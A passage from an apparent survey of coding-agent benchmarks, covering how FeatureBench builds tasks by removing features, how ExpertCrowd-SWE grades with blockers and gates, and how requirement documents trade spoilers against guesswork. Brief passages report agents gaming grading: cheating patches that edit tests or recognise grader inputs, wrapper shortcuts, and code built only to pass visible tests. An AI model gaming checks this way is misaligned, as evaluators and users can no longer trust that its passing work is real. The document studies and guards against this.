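SWE-Dev has no pass-to-pass tests, so removing one feature can break others without anyone noticing. If the builders empty `format_date` along with the rest of the CSV code, every other feature that prints a date stops working. Zhou and colleagues designed FeatureBench to prevent this. They use pass-to-pass tests not only to grade the agent, as other benchmarks do, but also earlier, to decide which code to remove.

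The program first runs every test file in a project and keeps the files in which every test passes. Each of these can become the fail-to-pass file for a task. During the runs, Python's tracing facility records which functions call which. The program turns this record into a dependency graph, with a node for each function and an arrow from each function to those it calls.

A test file imports helpers as well as the feature it tests, so a language model reads the file and picks out the functions under test. To check this step, experts labelled all 605 imports in a 30-task subset and found that 158 were under test. The published accuracy figures imply that the model selected 174 imports, 141 of them correctly, so it missed 17 and wrongly included 33 helpers. These errors affect which code is removed, because the program removes the selected functions first.

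For pass-to-pass tests, the program then randomly chooses up to five other test files that don't test any of the selected functions. If very few files qualify, the model has probably misclassified a common helper as part of the feature, so the program reviews the selection by checking how often each function is called.

Next, the program searches the graph breadth-first, working outwards from the selected functions one layer of calls at a time. It keeps any function that the pass-to-pass tests ran and removes any others it reaches. It follows the arrows only from the functions it removes. The search ends when no functions are left to check, or when the removed code reaches a random limit between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.

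Finally, the program verifies the result in three ways:

- With the code removed, the pass-to-pass tests must still pass and the fail-to-pass tests must fail.
- The helpers that the fail-to-pass tests need must still be available.
- With the code restored, all the tests must pass.

For the first check, Zhou and colleagues write in their main text that all the fail-to-pass tests must fail, but in their appendix they require only that the share still passing stay below a threshold. That threshold is 30% in the sample settings for one project. An agent could then earn some partial credit without writing any code, although it could not resolve the task.

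### Six functions by hand

Suppose the report-saving project has six functions, with arrows pointing to the functions that each one calls:

```
export_csv ---> format_row ---> format_date <--- email_summary
    |
    +---------> open_output <--- export_json
```

The CSV test file is the fail-to-pass file, and the language model correctly selects `export_csv` as the function under test. The project also has separate test files for JSON export and email summaries.

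If the random sample includes both of those files, their tests run every function except `export_csv` and `format_row`. The search starts at `export_csv` and removes it. It then checks the two functions that `export_csv` calls. It removes `format_row` but keeps `open_output` because the JSON tests ran it. It also checks `format_date`, which `format_row` calls, and keeps it because the email tests ran it. The agent has to write the two removed functions, and the rest of the project still works.

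If the sample includes only the JSON tests, no sampled test runs `format_date`. It then appears to belong only to CSV export, so the program removes it too.

| Function | JSON and email tests sampled | Only JSON tests sampled |
|---|---|---|
| `export_csv` | Removed | Removed |
| `format_row` | Removed | Removed |
| `format_date` | Kept | Removed |
| `open_output` | Kept | Kept |
| `export_json` | Outside the search | Outside the search |
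| `email_summary` | Outside the search | Outside the search, but now broken |

The faulty task still meets all three conditions. The JSON tests pass, the CSV tests fail, the helpers are available, and everything works once the removed code is restored. But `email_summary` now calls a function that does not exist. An agent that puts its date formatting directly into `format_row` will resolve the task and leave the email feature broken. A more careful agent may find the broken call and restore `format_date`, but this doesn't raise its score. The agent can also learn the missing function's name and inputs from the call.

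The risk depends on how many test files use the shared function. If the program picks five files from 50 and only one of the 50 runs `format_date`, the sample will miss it 90% of the time. If five files run it, the chance of missing it is 58%, and if 20 do, it is 7%. The program will therefore often remove functions that only a few features share, but it will usually keep those used throughout the project. Sampling more files would preserve more shared functions, but it would also keep more of the feature's own code and leave the agent less to write.

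*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 tasks in six programming languages, has a similar problem. It empties every traced function that it can edit, including those that other features use. In a task from cloud-init, a program that configures new cloud servers, the agent restored the missing code for two kinds of network settings, and its first checks succeeded. When it ran more of the project's tests, it got 14 failures and 12 errors. It traced them to `uniq_list`, a shared function that was still empty, and repaired it. The agent could find the damage because the project's other tests were still in place. FeatureBench's first level also deletes only the fail-to-pass test file, so an agent there could likewise find the fault by running the email tests.

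Tracing can miss dependencies too. Yu and colleagues note that their Python tracer does not automatically cover compiled extensions, separate processes started by a test, or a test's setup and teardown code. A function used only in those places would look unused. FeatureBench's verification should catch many such errors, because a sampled test that needs the function will fail once the function is removed, but it will miss an error if the only tests that need the function are outside the sample.

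### Extending a codebase or building from scratch

One FeatureBench task, used at both difficulty levels, comes from Liger-Kernel, a library of fast routines for training language models. The agent has to write layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers inside a neural network.

At level 1, the agent works in the Liger-Kernel repository with that routine missing. It can read the neighbouring routines, copy their conventions and call their helpers. At level 2, the evaluators delete the whole repository, and the agent builds the routine in a new package called `agent_code`. It still receives the interface. To grade the result, the evaluators restore the original repository and run tests that call the agent's package.

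Zhou and colleagues regard level 2 as substantially harder, because the agent has no surrounding code to show how the feature should behave. Their results give only weak support for this. The published percentages imply 166 tasks at level 1 and 34 at level 2, where the best agent resolved three. Four of the seven agents also had a higher passed rate at level 2 than at level 1. At level 2 the agent doesn't have to fit its code into an existing design, which may partly make up for the lack of examples.

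It is unclear how much of the feature's code remains at level 1. Zhou and colleagues write that they remove definitions and imports along with the code inside each function, unlike the earlier benchmark commit0, which leaves the definitions in place. Shayanfar and colleagues, who examined all 200 tasks, report that most retain interface signatures as stubs, meaning functions with a name and inputs but no working code. The difference may matter little for the main functions, because the requirement document gives their signatures and file paths. For internal helpers, a stub would show the agent how the original developers had divided the work.

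### Making tasks larger

Call-tree depth is one way to adjust difficulty. Another, used by Yu and colleagues, is to combine the code behind several test files from the same project. They count shared functions once, empty all the functions together, and check that each test file still has at least one failing test. Of their 600 tasks, 116 use one test file and 484 use two to nine.

One of the larger tasks comes from Kompendium, a library that generates documentation for web services. Seven test files cover features such as authentication, examples and nested resources. Each test file runs at most 40 of the emptied functions, and together they run 94. The parts of the task depend on each other, because 36 of those functions are run by more than one test file.

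In 229 of the 484 combined tasks (47%), the test files fall into groups that share no traced functions with each other, so each of these tasks may be more like several separate jobs than one large feature. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest resolved rate in SWE-Nexus, at 37.8%. The average rate across 12 models in Claude Code fell from 55.2% on easy tasks to 7.4% on hard ones. Yu and colleagues set these difficulty levels by the number of test files and the size of the solution, so part of the drop comes from hard tasks requiring more work.

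### What the method saves

Removing features takes much less human work than preparing pull requests. For FeatureBench, people wrote only the installation commands, which took about three minutes per project, or roughly an hour for all 24. Automated steps then produced 3,825 candidate tasks, which Zhou and colleagues filtered to 200. For SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, engineers had to rebuild old environments and writers had to complete the task descriptions.

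Many of the savings come from sharing one working environment among several tasks. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a method that combines pull requests and removal. The method takes a merged pull request and undoes its effect in a recent version of the same project. If reversing the old patch no longer works, a program looks for the matching code in its present location. If that fails too, an agent gets up to four attempts to rewrite the current code to remove the change. Of the 900 finished tasks, which include bug fixes as well as features, 615 needed the agent.

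The 900 tasks required 388 environments. Setup took 1,349 hours of computing, compared with 3,240 hours for a separate environment per task, and storage fell by 71%. The total cost fell by only 11%, from $1,917 to $1,710, partly because the agent's work added expense. The larger benefit may be reliability, since a current version of a project is usually easier to install than one from several years ago.

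### Code shaped by the missing feature

The main objection to removal is that the gap is artificial: nobody worked on a version of the project with only this code missing, and the surrounding code was written with the feature in mind. Suppose `open_output` has an option for line endings that its developers added only because CSV files needed it. The option remains after CSV export is removed because the JSON tests run `open_output`. An agent restoring CSV export can use the existing option, whereas the original developers had to discover the need for it and change a shared function without breaking JSON export.

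Shayanfar and colleagues' comparison of reference solutions points to the same limitation. FeatureBench's solutions consist almost entirely of added lines because they restore code that the builders removed. In FEA-Bench, about a third of the edited lines fall outside the new functions and classes. FeatureBench therefore tests whether an agent can write a large amount of missing code that fits its surroundings, but it requires little change to existing code to accommodate a feature.

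Line counts also overstate how much code is missing. Comments and docstrings make up 33.8% of the lines in FeatureBench's reference solutions, and an agent can usually pass the tests without restoring them. When Claude Opus 4.6 resolved a task, its patch tended to have fewer lines, functions and files than the reference. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found simpler designs or that the tests may not cover everything. Incomplete test coverage is a plausible explanation for some of the largest cuts. FeatureBench's reference solutions for setuptools, a packaging tool, average 3,283 lines across 50 files, with only 30 fail-to-pass checks.

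Test files also don't always correspond to single features, because developers may spread the tests for one feature over several files or test several features in one. The line limit is arbitrary too, and a search that reaches it can leave part of a feature in the code.

Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the leftover structure makes tasks easier. Each of their tasks has a counterpart in the project's history, so they could give the same agents both versions. One starts from the code as it was before the pull request, and the other from recent code with the change removed. The recent code has developed around the feature, so agents should do better on that version if the leftovers help.

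Four agents attempted 100 feature tasks in both versions and did almost equally well, solving 182 of 400 with the old code and 185 with the recent code. An agent solved only the old version in 25 cases and only the recent version in 28. A sample of this size could still hide a difference of a few percentage points. Qi and colleagues followed the boundaries of real pull requests and rejected reconstructions whose size differed too much from the original. Their result is good evidence that removal can preserve a task's difficulty under those conditions, but cuts based on a test file, like those in FeatureBench, have no historical counterpart to compare against.

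## Writing new tasks, from single changes to whole programs

Tasks based on pull requests or removed features use code that developers have already written and, in most cases, published. To get tasks without a public solution, some benchmark builders have engineers devise and implement a change to a real project. Others make the task much larger, giving the agent little or no code and requiring it to write a whole library or program.

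### New changes to real projects

DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in 2026, has 113 tasks in five programming languages. One task, described in DeepLearning.AI's article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, adds a feature to ABS, a small programming language. ABS programmers can already take part of a list by giving a start and an end position. The agent has to add an optional third number, the step, so that `value[0:10:2]` returns every second item. ABS has a public GitHub repository and only the requested change is new, although the article describes DeepSWE's code as private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSWE's tasks cover 91 repositories and that none of the requested changes had ever been merged.

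DeepSWE also uses new tests, written from the task description. Unlike many tests from pull requests, they can check behaviour without relying on names a developer happened to choose, so they should accept more correct solutions. The task descriptions are shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code.

Scores on DeepSWE rose quickly. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 58% and Gemini 3 Flash had 5%. By early October, on a revised version of the benchmark, four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%: Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about one task out of 113, so these results don't establish which of the four is best.

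### How engineers wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE

Vrdoljak and colleagues built ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, partly to tell such models apart. Its 100 tasks come from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Engineers from the network of Toptal, a company that supplies freelance experts, wrote the tasks, each working on a codebase they already knew. Many tasks combine two kinds of work, such as improving performance while preserving error handling, so not all are features in the narrow sense.

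An author first submits a draft containing the exact version of the repository, the request, and a plan for grading. A reviewer must approve the draft before the author builds anything. The author then writes the reference solution and the grader, sets up the environment, and runs Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. The author may use AI tools to help with the environment but not with the idea or the solution. Finally, a senior engineer checks the whole task, including the trial runs.

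The request must state what the team wants without prescribing how to do it. The median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent must find many details in the code. The rules for authors limit what they may leave out. A task may depend on an unwritten convention that the agent can discover in the repository, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository. The grader may not require a single implementation that the request gives no hint of.

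Task authors may not reuse a bug that someone has already fixed in public. They can start from an issue that is still open, provided they write their own solution and keep it unpublished. Most tasks also start from very recent code, with 82 of the 100 using versions from August or September 2026.

### Partial credit with limits

Each grader consists of weighted criteria, with a median of ten per task. Most criteria run the feature through the project's public interface and check the result. Language models judge some criteria in ten of the tasks, but those criteria account for less than 1% of the total weight.

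An author can mark a criterion as a blocker, which means that failing it caps the score. There are also gates, conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the agent violates them. If $c_i$ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and κ is the cap, the score for a run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails but no gate does} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

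where the weights add up to 1.

For the invented project that needs CSV export, the task author might give 0.4 for correct column names, 0.3 for handling commas inside a cell, and 0.3 for leaving the old file intact when an export fails. The last criterion is a blocker, so failing it caps the score at 0.6. The gate is that the project's existing tests still pass.

| Fault in the patch | Weighted sum | Final score |
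|---|---|---|
| Mishandles commas | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Destroys the old file when an export fails | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Makes CSV the default, which breaks an existing test | 1.0 | 0 |

Before accepting a task, the build program grades three versions of the repository. The version with the reference solution must score exactly 1. The untouched code and a version with only a comment added must both score 0, and every criterion must fail individually for each.

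Under this last rule, an ordinary pass-to-pass test cannot serve as a criterion by itself, because it succeeds on the untouched code. It has to be a gate, or part of a criterion that also checks something new. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates, so some of the others may do little to check that existing features still work.

Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which test the grader. For 35 tasks, the author supplied a different valid solution that the grader must accept. For 30, the grader must reject a patch written to cheat, for example by editing the tests or recognising the exact inputs that the grader uses. For 42, it must give a low score to a lazy or empty patch. The alternative solutions directly check whether the tests are too strict. The other 65 tasks have none, so for those tasks the evidence that the grader accepts other designs is mostly the judgement of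 the author and the reviewer.

### What the ExpertCrowd-SWE scores measure

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
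| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The 3.6-point gap between the first two could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. DeepSWE gives no partial credit, so its results are better compared with the full-credit column. Claude Opus 5.5 completes about 72% of DeepSWE tasks but earns full credit in about 27% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops from about 72% to 3%.

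Some of that drop comes from task selection, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks to be difficult for current frontier models. Suppose engineers write 200 tasks and a model solves 120. If the builders discard 100 of the tasks it solved, the model's score falls from 60% to 20% without any change in its ability. The ExpertCrowd-SWE scores therefore don't estimate how often an agent would complete a typical request from an engineer. Selection may also affect the ranking, since it removes tasks that particular models solve easily.

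Blockers and gates changed the scores only modestly. Blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of runs, and gates reduced the scores of 2.3% to zero. Without either, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and the order of the models would have been the same. The effect can be large on individual tasks. In a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages work queues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

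The hardest task was to add a new export format to the CirC compiler, and all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may be very hard, but a grader that accepts too few designs would also produce scores like these. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders on a sample of agent runs, which should help show which explanation is right.

### Private code from companies

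The projects in DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE are nearly all public, so a model's training data may include the code even if it doesn't include the change. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses private production code licensed from companies. The tasks are problems the companies' own engineers work on, which puts Real-SWE somewhere between writing new tasks and extracting old ones.

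In one task, a billing service has been issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and the rest collect no tax. Some customers are exempt regardless of how the business handles tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The code must also report the sale to the tax service once the customer has paid. The request is fewer than 200 words long, and the agent has to find out from the code and the connected services how each business is set up.

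Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest resolved rate on Real-SWE in September 2026, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, at 33.8%. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks. With eight runs per task, the five-point lead is a difference of four runs out of 80, and solving one task in all eight runs adds ten points. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 was 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra, so the order on Real-SWE is weak evidence about which model is better.

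Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. It has paid for access to private code, and it benefits if buyers believe that such code reveals weaknesses that public benchmarks miss. Outsiders can read sample tasks but can't inspect the codebases to check whether the grading is fair.

### Whole programs from a design

An agent that builds a whole program has to write far more code than one that makes a single change, and it may also have to decide how to organise the code. Benchmarks differ in how many of those decisions they leave to the agent.

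| Benchmark | What the agent or model receives | What it must produce | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevBench | Product requirement document and design diagrams | Design, code and tests, as separate tasks | Each stage separately |
| RealBench | Requirements and diagrams of every class | A complete Python repository | Hand-checked tests, plus human ratings |
| Commit0 | Documentation, empty functions and the tests | The code of a Python library | Share of the library's tests that pass |
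| ProgramBench | A program it can run but not read, and its documentation | Source code and a script to build it | Hidden tests of the program's behaviour |

DevBench, a 2024 benchmark also known as DevEval, is the earliest of the four. A different benchmark from the same year, made up of 1,874 functions from 117 repositories, is also called DevEval. DevBench's diagrams use UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for drawing the parts of a program and the connections between them. Because DevBench grades the stages of development separately, a model that designs poorly can still score well at writing code from a design it is given. Its 2024 evaluation predates all the current models.

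*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of input. It contains 61 Python repositories created after November 2024, averaging about 1,200 lines. Programmers extracted the requirements from each project's README, or wrote them if the README had none. A commercial program then derived two UML diagrams from the finished code. The package diagram shows which modules import which, and the class diagram lists every class with its attributes, methods, and a description of what each method does. The model therefore receives a design known to work, detailed enough that much of the remaining job is filling in the methods.

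The models that Li and colleagues tested on RealBench, which date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could follow the diagrams but still usually failed to produce working code from them. The best average scores were 91% for the share of classes and functions written, 45% for the share that ran, and 19% for the share of tests passed.

The better way to generate the code depended on the repository's size. For repositories under 500 lines, models passed 25.5% of the tests when they wrote everything at once and 21.8% when they wrote one file at a time. For those above 2,000 lines, they passed 5.8% writing everything at once and 13.4% writing one file at a time. None of these methods let the model run its code and repair it, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current agent would achieve.

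### Libraries from their documentation

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts with finished Python libraries and deletes almost all the working code. Functions with docstrings, which it treats as public, keep their names and docstrings but lose their bodies. Private helper functions are removed entirely. The agent has to write the missing code so that the library passes its own tests, which the agent can read and run any number of times.

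The specification is the library's documentation website, saved as a PDF. The shortest has more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the longest has about 300,000. Zhao and colleagues accepted only libraries that had a user guide, a full reference, and tests covering over 90% of the code. This left 54 libraries, 16 of which form an easier "lite" set.

In 2024 the best-scoring agent, OpenHands, passed 43% of the tests in the lite set and 15% overall. No agent completed a whole library. Results varied greatly between libraries. With a simpler agent that Zhao and colleagues built, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 179 of the 215 tests for cachetools, which stores results for reuse, and none of the 5,663 for babel, which adapts software to different languages. These scores are two years old, and current agents could almost certainly do far better.

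Giving the model more of the specification did not always help. The model passed fewer tests when Zhao and colleagues added the first 10,000 tokens of the documentation to its prompt. Choosing 10,000 tokens by their relevance to the module worked better than taking the first 10,000, so a complete specification is of limited use to an agent that can't find the relevant parts.

### Programs the agent can run but not read

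Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, object that benchmarks like Commit0 leave the model few design decisions because they provide a skeleton of functions and classes. Instead of a skeleton, ProgramBench gives the agent a program already compiled into machine code, along with its documentation. File permissions let the agent run the program but not read the machine code. The agent must write new source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The task instructions reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also forbid shortcuts such as writing a wrapper that calls the original program.

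If the report-saving tool were a ProgramBench task, the agent could use the original program to export a report with a comma in one cell, then look at the file. If the original puts quotation marks around that cell, the new program must too. The agent can discover almost any required behaviour by running the original, if it thinks to test for it.

The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, and their median length is 8,635 lines. Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the tests. The agent could read the source code and kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier tests had missed. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirmed that the program exits normally. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed.

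This produces a median of 770 tests per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The difference is mostly due to projects with few tests of their own. In twelve projects with dedicated tests of the program's overall behaviour, the developers' tests ran slightly more of the code than the generated ones.

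None of the nine models in the first evaluation, in May 2026, passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It solved the task at two reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a later result of 7.0% for that model, or 14 of the 200 programs, which placed it third among 66 models.

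That figure may understate Claude Fable 5.1's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 fell back to a less capable model on every ProgramBench task because of Anthropic's protective policies. If Claude Fable 5.1 also fell back on some tasks, its score partly measures the less capable model.

As on FeatureBench, the large number of tests also keeps the resolved rate low. An agent with an independent 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass them all only 2% of the time.

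The tests don't measure code quality. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Models also wrote fewer and longer functions. ProgramBench lets agents make design decisions, but it penalises bad ones only if they make the program behave incorrectly.

*ProgramBench Vetted* is a 50-task remake of ProgramBench by Vetto, a company that builds such tasks. Vetto audited the original and designed extra controls against duplicate tests, faulty environments, unfair checks and opportunities to cheat. Duplicates matter for partial credit because they count the same behaviour several times. Yang and colleagues had found no tests that relied on undocumented options, but that check would not have caught duplicates. O'Connell (2026) presents *MirrorCode*, a similar test from the research group Epoch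 AI, as a way to find the largest project that AI can complete alone.

In all four whole-program benchmarks, the work ends once the code is written. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also tests later changes. In its version-upgrade tasks, the agent builds a system and then changes its behaviour release by release. As with FeatureArc, agents must build on their own earlier code, and an attempt succeeds only if every stage is right. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, only 2.9% of attempts at these tasks succeeded, and no model solved more than 8.8%.

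### How written tasks compare with extracted ones

| | New change (ExpertCrowd-SWE) | Whole program (ProgramBench) | Merged pull request (SWE-Bench Pro) | Removed feature (FeatureBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main work for people | Writing the request, solution and grader | Choosing programs and checking automated steps | Rebuilding environments and completing descriptions | Writing installation commands |
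| Tasks | 100 | 200 | 1,865 | 200 |
| Solution already public | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| What defines correct behaviour | The author's request and grader | The original program | Developers' tests and added requirements | Developers' tests |

Writing new changes takes far more skilled labour than any other method. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but after review and selection the final tasks came from only 17 of them. Having so few tasks makes scores less precise, with margins of 3.3 to 5.5 points depending on the model. Halving those margins would take roughly 400 tasks. Extraction could supply that many with fairly little labour, as it did for SWE-Dev.

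The extra labour produces a solution that no model could have seen during training. This advantage can be lost, because a project's developers may later add the same feature. Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the projects for such changes and keep 76 of the 100 tasks private. Whole-program benchmarks mostly lack this advantage, since the original source code is public. RealBench used new repositories to reduce the risk that models had seen the code, but models trained since 2025 may have.

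New tasks are also somewhat less realistic than merged pull requests. ExpertCrowd-SWE relies on the author and the reviewer to judge what a real team would want, although open issues provide outside evidence for some tasks.

Authors who write a new task control its specification. They can settle an ambiguity by changing the request or the grader, whereas someone working from an old pull request has to explain another developer's decisions. But an author who writes the request, the solution and the grader can easily overlook an interpretation that someone else would see. This risk is greater when the request is short. Going by the medians, requests in ExpertCrowd-SWE have about a third of a word per line of the reference solution, compared with about six words per line in FeatureBench.

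## Deciding what the requirement document reveals

A benchmark's builders must describe every task to the agent in writing, and hidden tests make that description hard to get right. As the Open Library task showed, an agent can build exactly what the user wanted and still fail if the description omits a name that the tests use. But if the description lists every function with its inputs and outputs, the agent no longer has to design that part itself. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study of the hints that benchmarks add to their tasks, calls the problem of missing names "guesswork" and the design decisions that a description gives away "spoilers".

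### One request in four versions

Suppose again that the report-saving project needs CSV export. Its requirement document could take any of these forms:

| Version | What the model receives | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User-facing wish | "I'd like to open my reports in a spreadsheet." | The file format, the exact behaviour, and the names and location of the code |
| Behavioural specification | "Reports can be saved as CSV files. The first line contains the column names. Cells that contain a comma are in quotation marks. JSON remains the default." | The names, location and structure of the code |
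| Specification with interface | The same text, plus "Add `export_csv(report, path)` to `reports/export.py`. It writes the report to `path` and returns nothing." | How the function works and which helpers it needs |
| Specification with visible tests | The same text and interface, plus the grading tests | How to make the tests pass |

One of the grading tests might be:

```python
from reports.export import export_csv
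from reports.model import Report

def test_comma_in_cell(tmp_path):
    report = Report(columns=["name", "total"], rows=[["Smith, J.", 12]])
    export_csv(report, tmp_path / "out.csv")
    assert (tmp_path / "out.csv").read_bytes() == b'name,total\n"Smith, J.",12\n'
```

A model that receives only the wish might reasonably produce an Excel file. With the behavioural specification it should choose CSV, but if it names its function `save_csv`, the test crashes on the first line, before checking the output.

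The interface prevents that crash, but the test can still reject good work. The test's last line requires every row to end with a single line-feed character (`\n`). Python's standard CSV writer puts a carriage return before the line feed by default, and spreadsheet programs generally open both kinds of file. A model that used the default would fail the test without breaking any stated requirement. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), language-model judges flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for such tests, even though that benchmark adds requirements and interfaces.

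If the model could see the tests, it would learn the line ending and what it can skip. For example, a patch that mishandles quotation marks still passes if no test has a quotation mark inside a cell.

### Realistic requests or fair grading

FeatBench leaves out implementation hints, and Shayanfar and colleagues give a practical argument for doing so. If engineers hand an agent only a user-facing requirement, a benchmark that supplies detailed signatures does not test whether the agent can find the right place in the code and design the interface. They add that supplying signatures is representative of how teams work when they design the interface before delegating. *SpecBench* (2026) objects more broadly that most benchmarks assume a "perfect specification" and so skip the stage at which developers work out what to build.

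Real requests contain much less detail than benchmark tasks. In *RealSWE* (unrelated to Specific Labs' Real-SWE), Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) analysed the opening requests from 718 conversations between developers and coding agents. Of the feature requests, 91% described the wanted feature with little or no further information, compared with 4% of those in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

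To measure the effect, they shortened and reworded 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, keeping the tests the same. All seven models did worse. The average drop was 9.1 percentage points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on the 189 feature tasks. The rewording preserved technical details such as code and file paths, so some of the short feature requests may still have contained the names the tests needed.

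Zhou and colleagues argue that explicit interfaces make grading fairer. A vague requirement has many valid implementations, most of which would fail any given set of tests, so graders would need to inspect the code by hand or ask a language model to judge it. FeatureBench therefore specifies the interface, and its prompt includes a warning that the agent may fail every test if it uses the wrong names.

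Fairness is a stronger reason to reveal function names when the tests call new functions. If the document omits those names, a low score could mean either that the agent cannot build the feature or that it chose different names. Fairness is a weaker reason in FeatBench, whose features only change existing functions.

### How much of the interface a test needs

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the interface helps agents on FeatureBench's lite set, a random sample of 30 tasks. They removed the signatures and import paths from the requirement documents. In a separate experiment, they gave the agent the grading tests.

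| Model | Standard document | Without interface | With visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0% (3 tasks) | 3.3% (1 task) | 60.0% (18 tasks) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 20.0% (6 tasks) | 16.7% (5 tasks) | 63.3% (19 tasks) |

Removing the interface lowered the result by two tasks for one model and one task for the other, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a marked decline. Running the same agent twice could produce differences of that size. When a senior engineer revised the wording of the same 30 documents, GPT-5.1-Codex's result rose from five tasks to six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that interfaces matter much on FeatureBench. Agents may have recovered some of the names from the remaining code, which often still contains stubs of the missing functions or calls to them.

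*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* has larger samples and also examines which names a document needs to include. It keeps a new name only if the reference solution defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the reference solution uses it. In the CSV example, `export_csv` qualifies because the test calls it. A helper such as `format_row` does not, since the agent can give its own helper any name or do without one.

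By this rule, existing benchmarks reveal far more than necessary. Li and colleagues include every new function and class in FEA-Bench's hints, a total of 449 names across the 142 tasks that the researchers examined. The narrower rule selects 79 names. It selects none in 98 of the tasks, because their tests reach the new feature through existing code.

The researchers then varied how much detail they gave about each selected name, using 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the tests depend on a new name. A "declaration" gives the name, its type, its file and, for functions, the signature. The fullest hints add behaviour descriptions, which a language model wrote from the reference solution. The table gives the number of tasks each model resolved in a single run.

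| Model | No hints | Names only | Declarations | Declarations and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | 37 | 50 | 39 |

With declarations, all three models resolved eight to thirteen more tasks, which is much better evidence that providing interfaces helps than the FeatureBench experiment. But on 44 FEA-Bench tasks chosen in the same way, they resolved at most two more. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 33 of those 44 without any hints, so it must have found the declared names in the task description, guessed them from the project's conventions or remembered them from training.

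The evidence on descriptions is too inconsistent to use. They appear to have reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.6 Luna resolved by eleven. But DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 49 tasks, up from 19, when the researchers gave it similar descriptions in a different layout. Results also varied between runs with identical hints. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 20 of the 68 tasks with declarations in one experiment, but only 17 of 131 in another that included nearly all of the same tasks.

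Declarations are a sensible default when tests depend on new names, because they prevent naming failures and leave the internal design to the agent. They don't cover other unstated requirements, such as the line endings in the CSV test.

### When the agent can see or run the tests

Visible tests had a far larger effect on FeatureBench results than the interface did. With them, Gemini 3 Pro solved 15 more of the 30 sampled tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 13 more, gains too large to plausibly be due to chance. Tests supply details that the document leaves out, and they let an agent find its own mistakes. But an agent can also write code that passes the tests and does little else, and the resolved rate does not measure how often this happened.

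*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what agents deliver in this situation. The agents received a working data table built with React, a framework for web interfaces, and had to build an equivalent in another framework, Angular. The instructions called for a library of reusable components and explicitly ruled out a one-off demo. The agents could run the original table, so they did not have to guess how the new one should behave.

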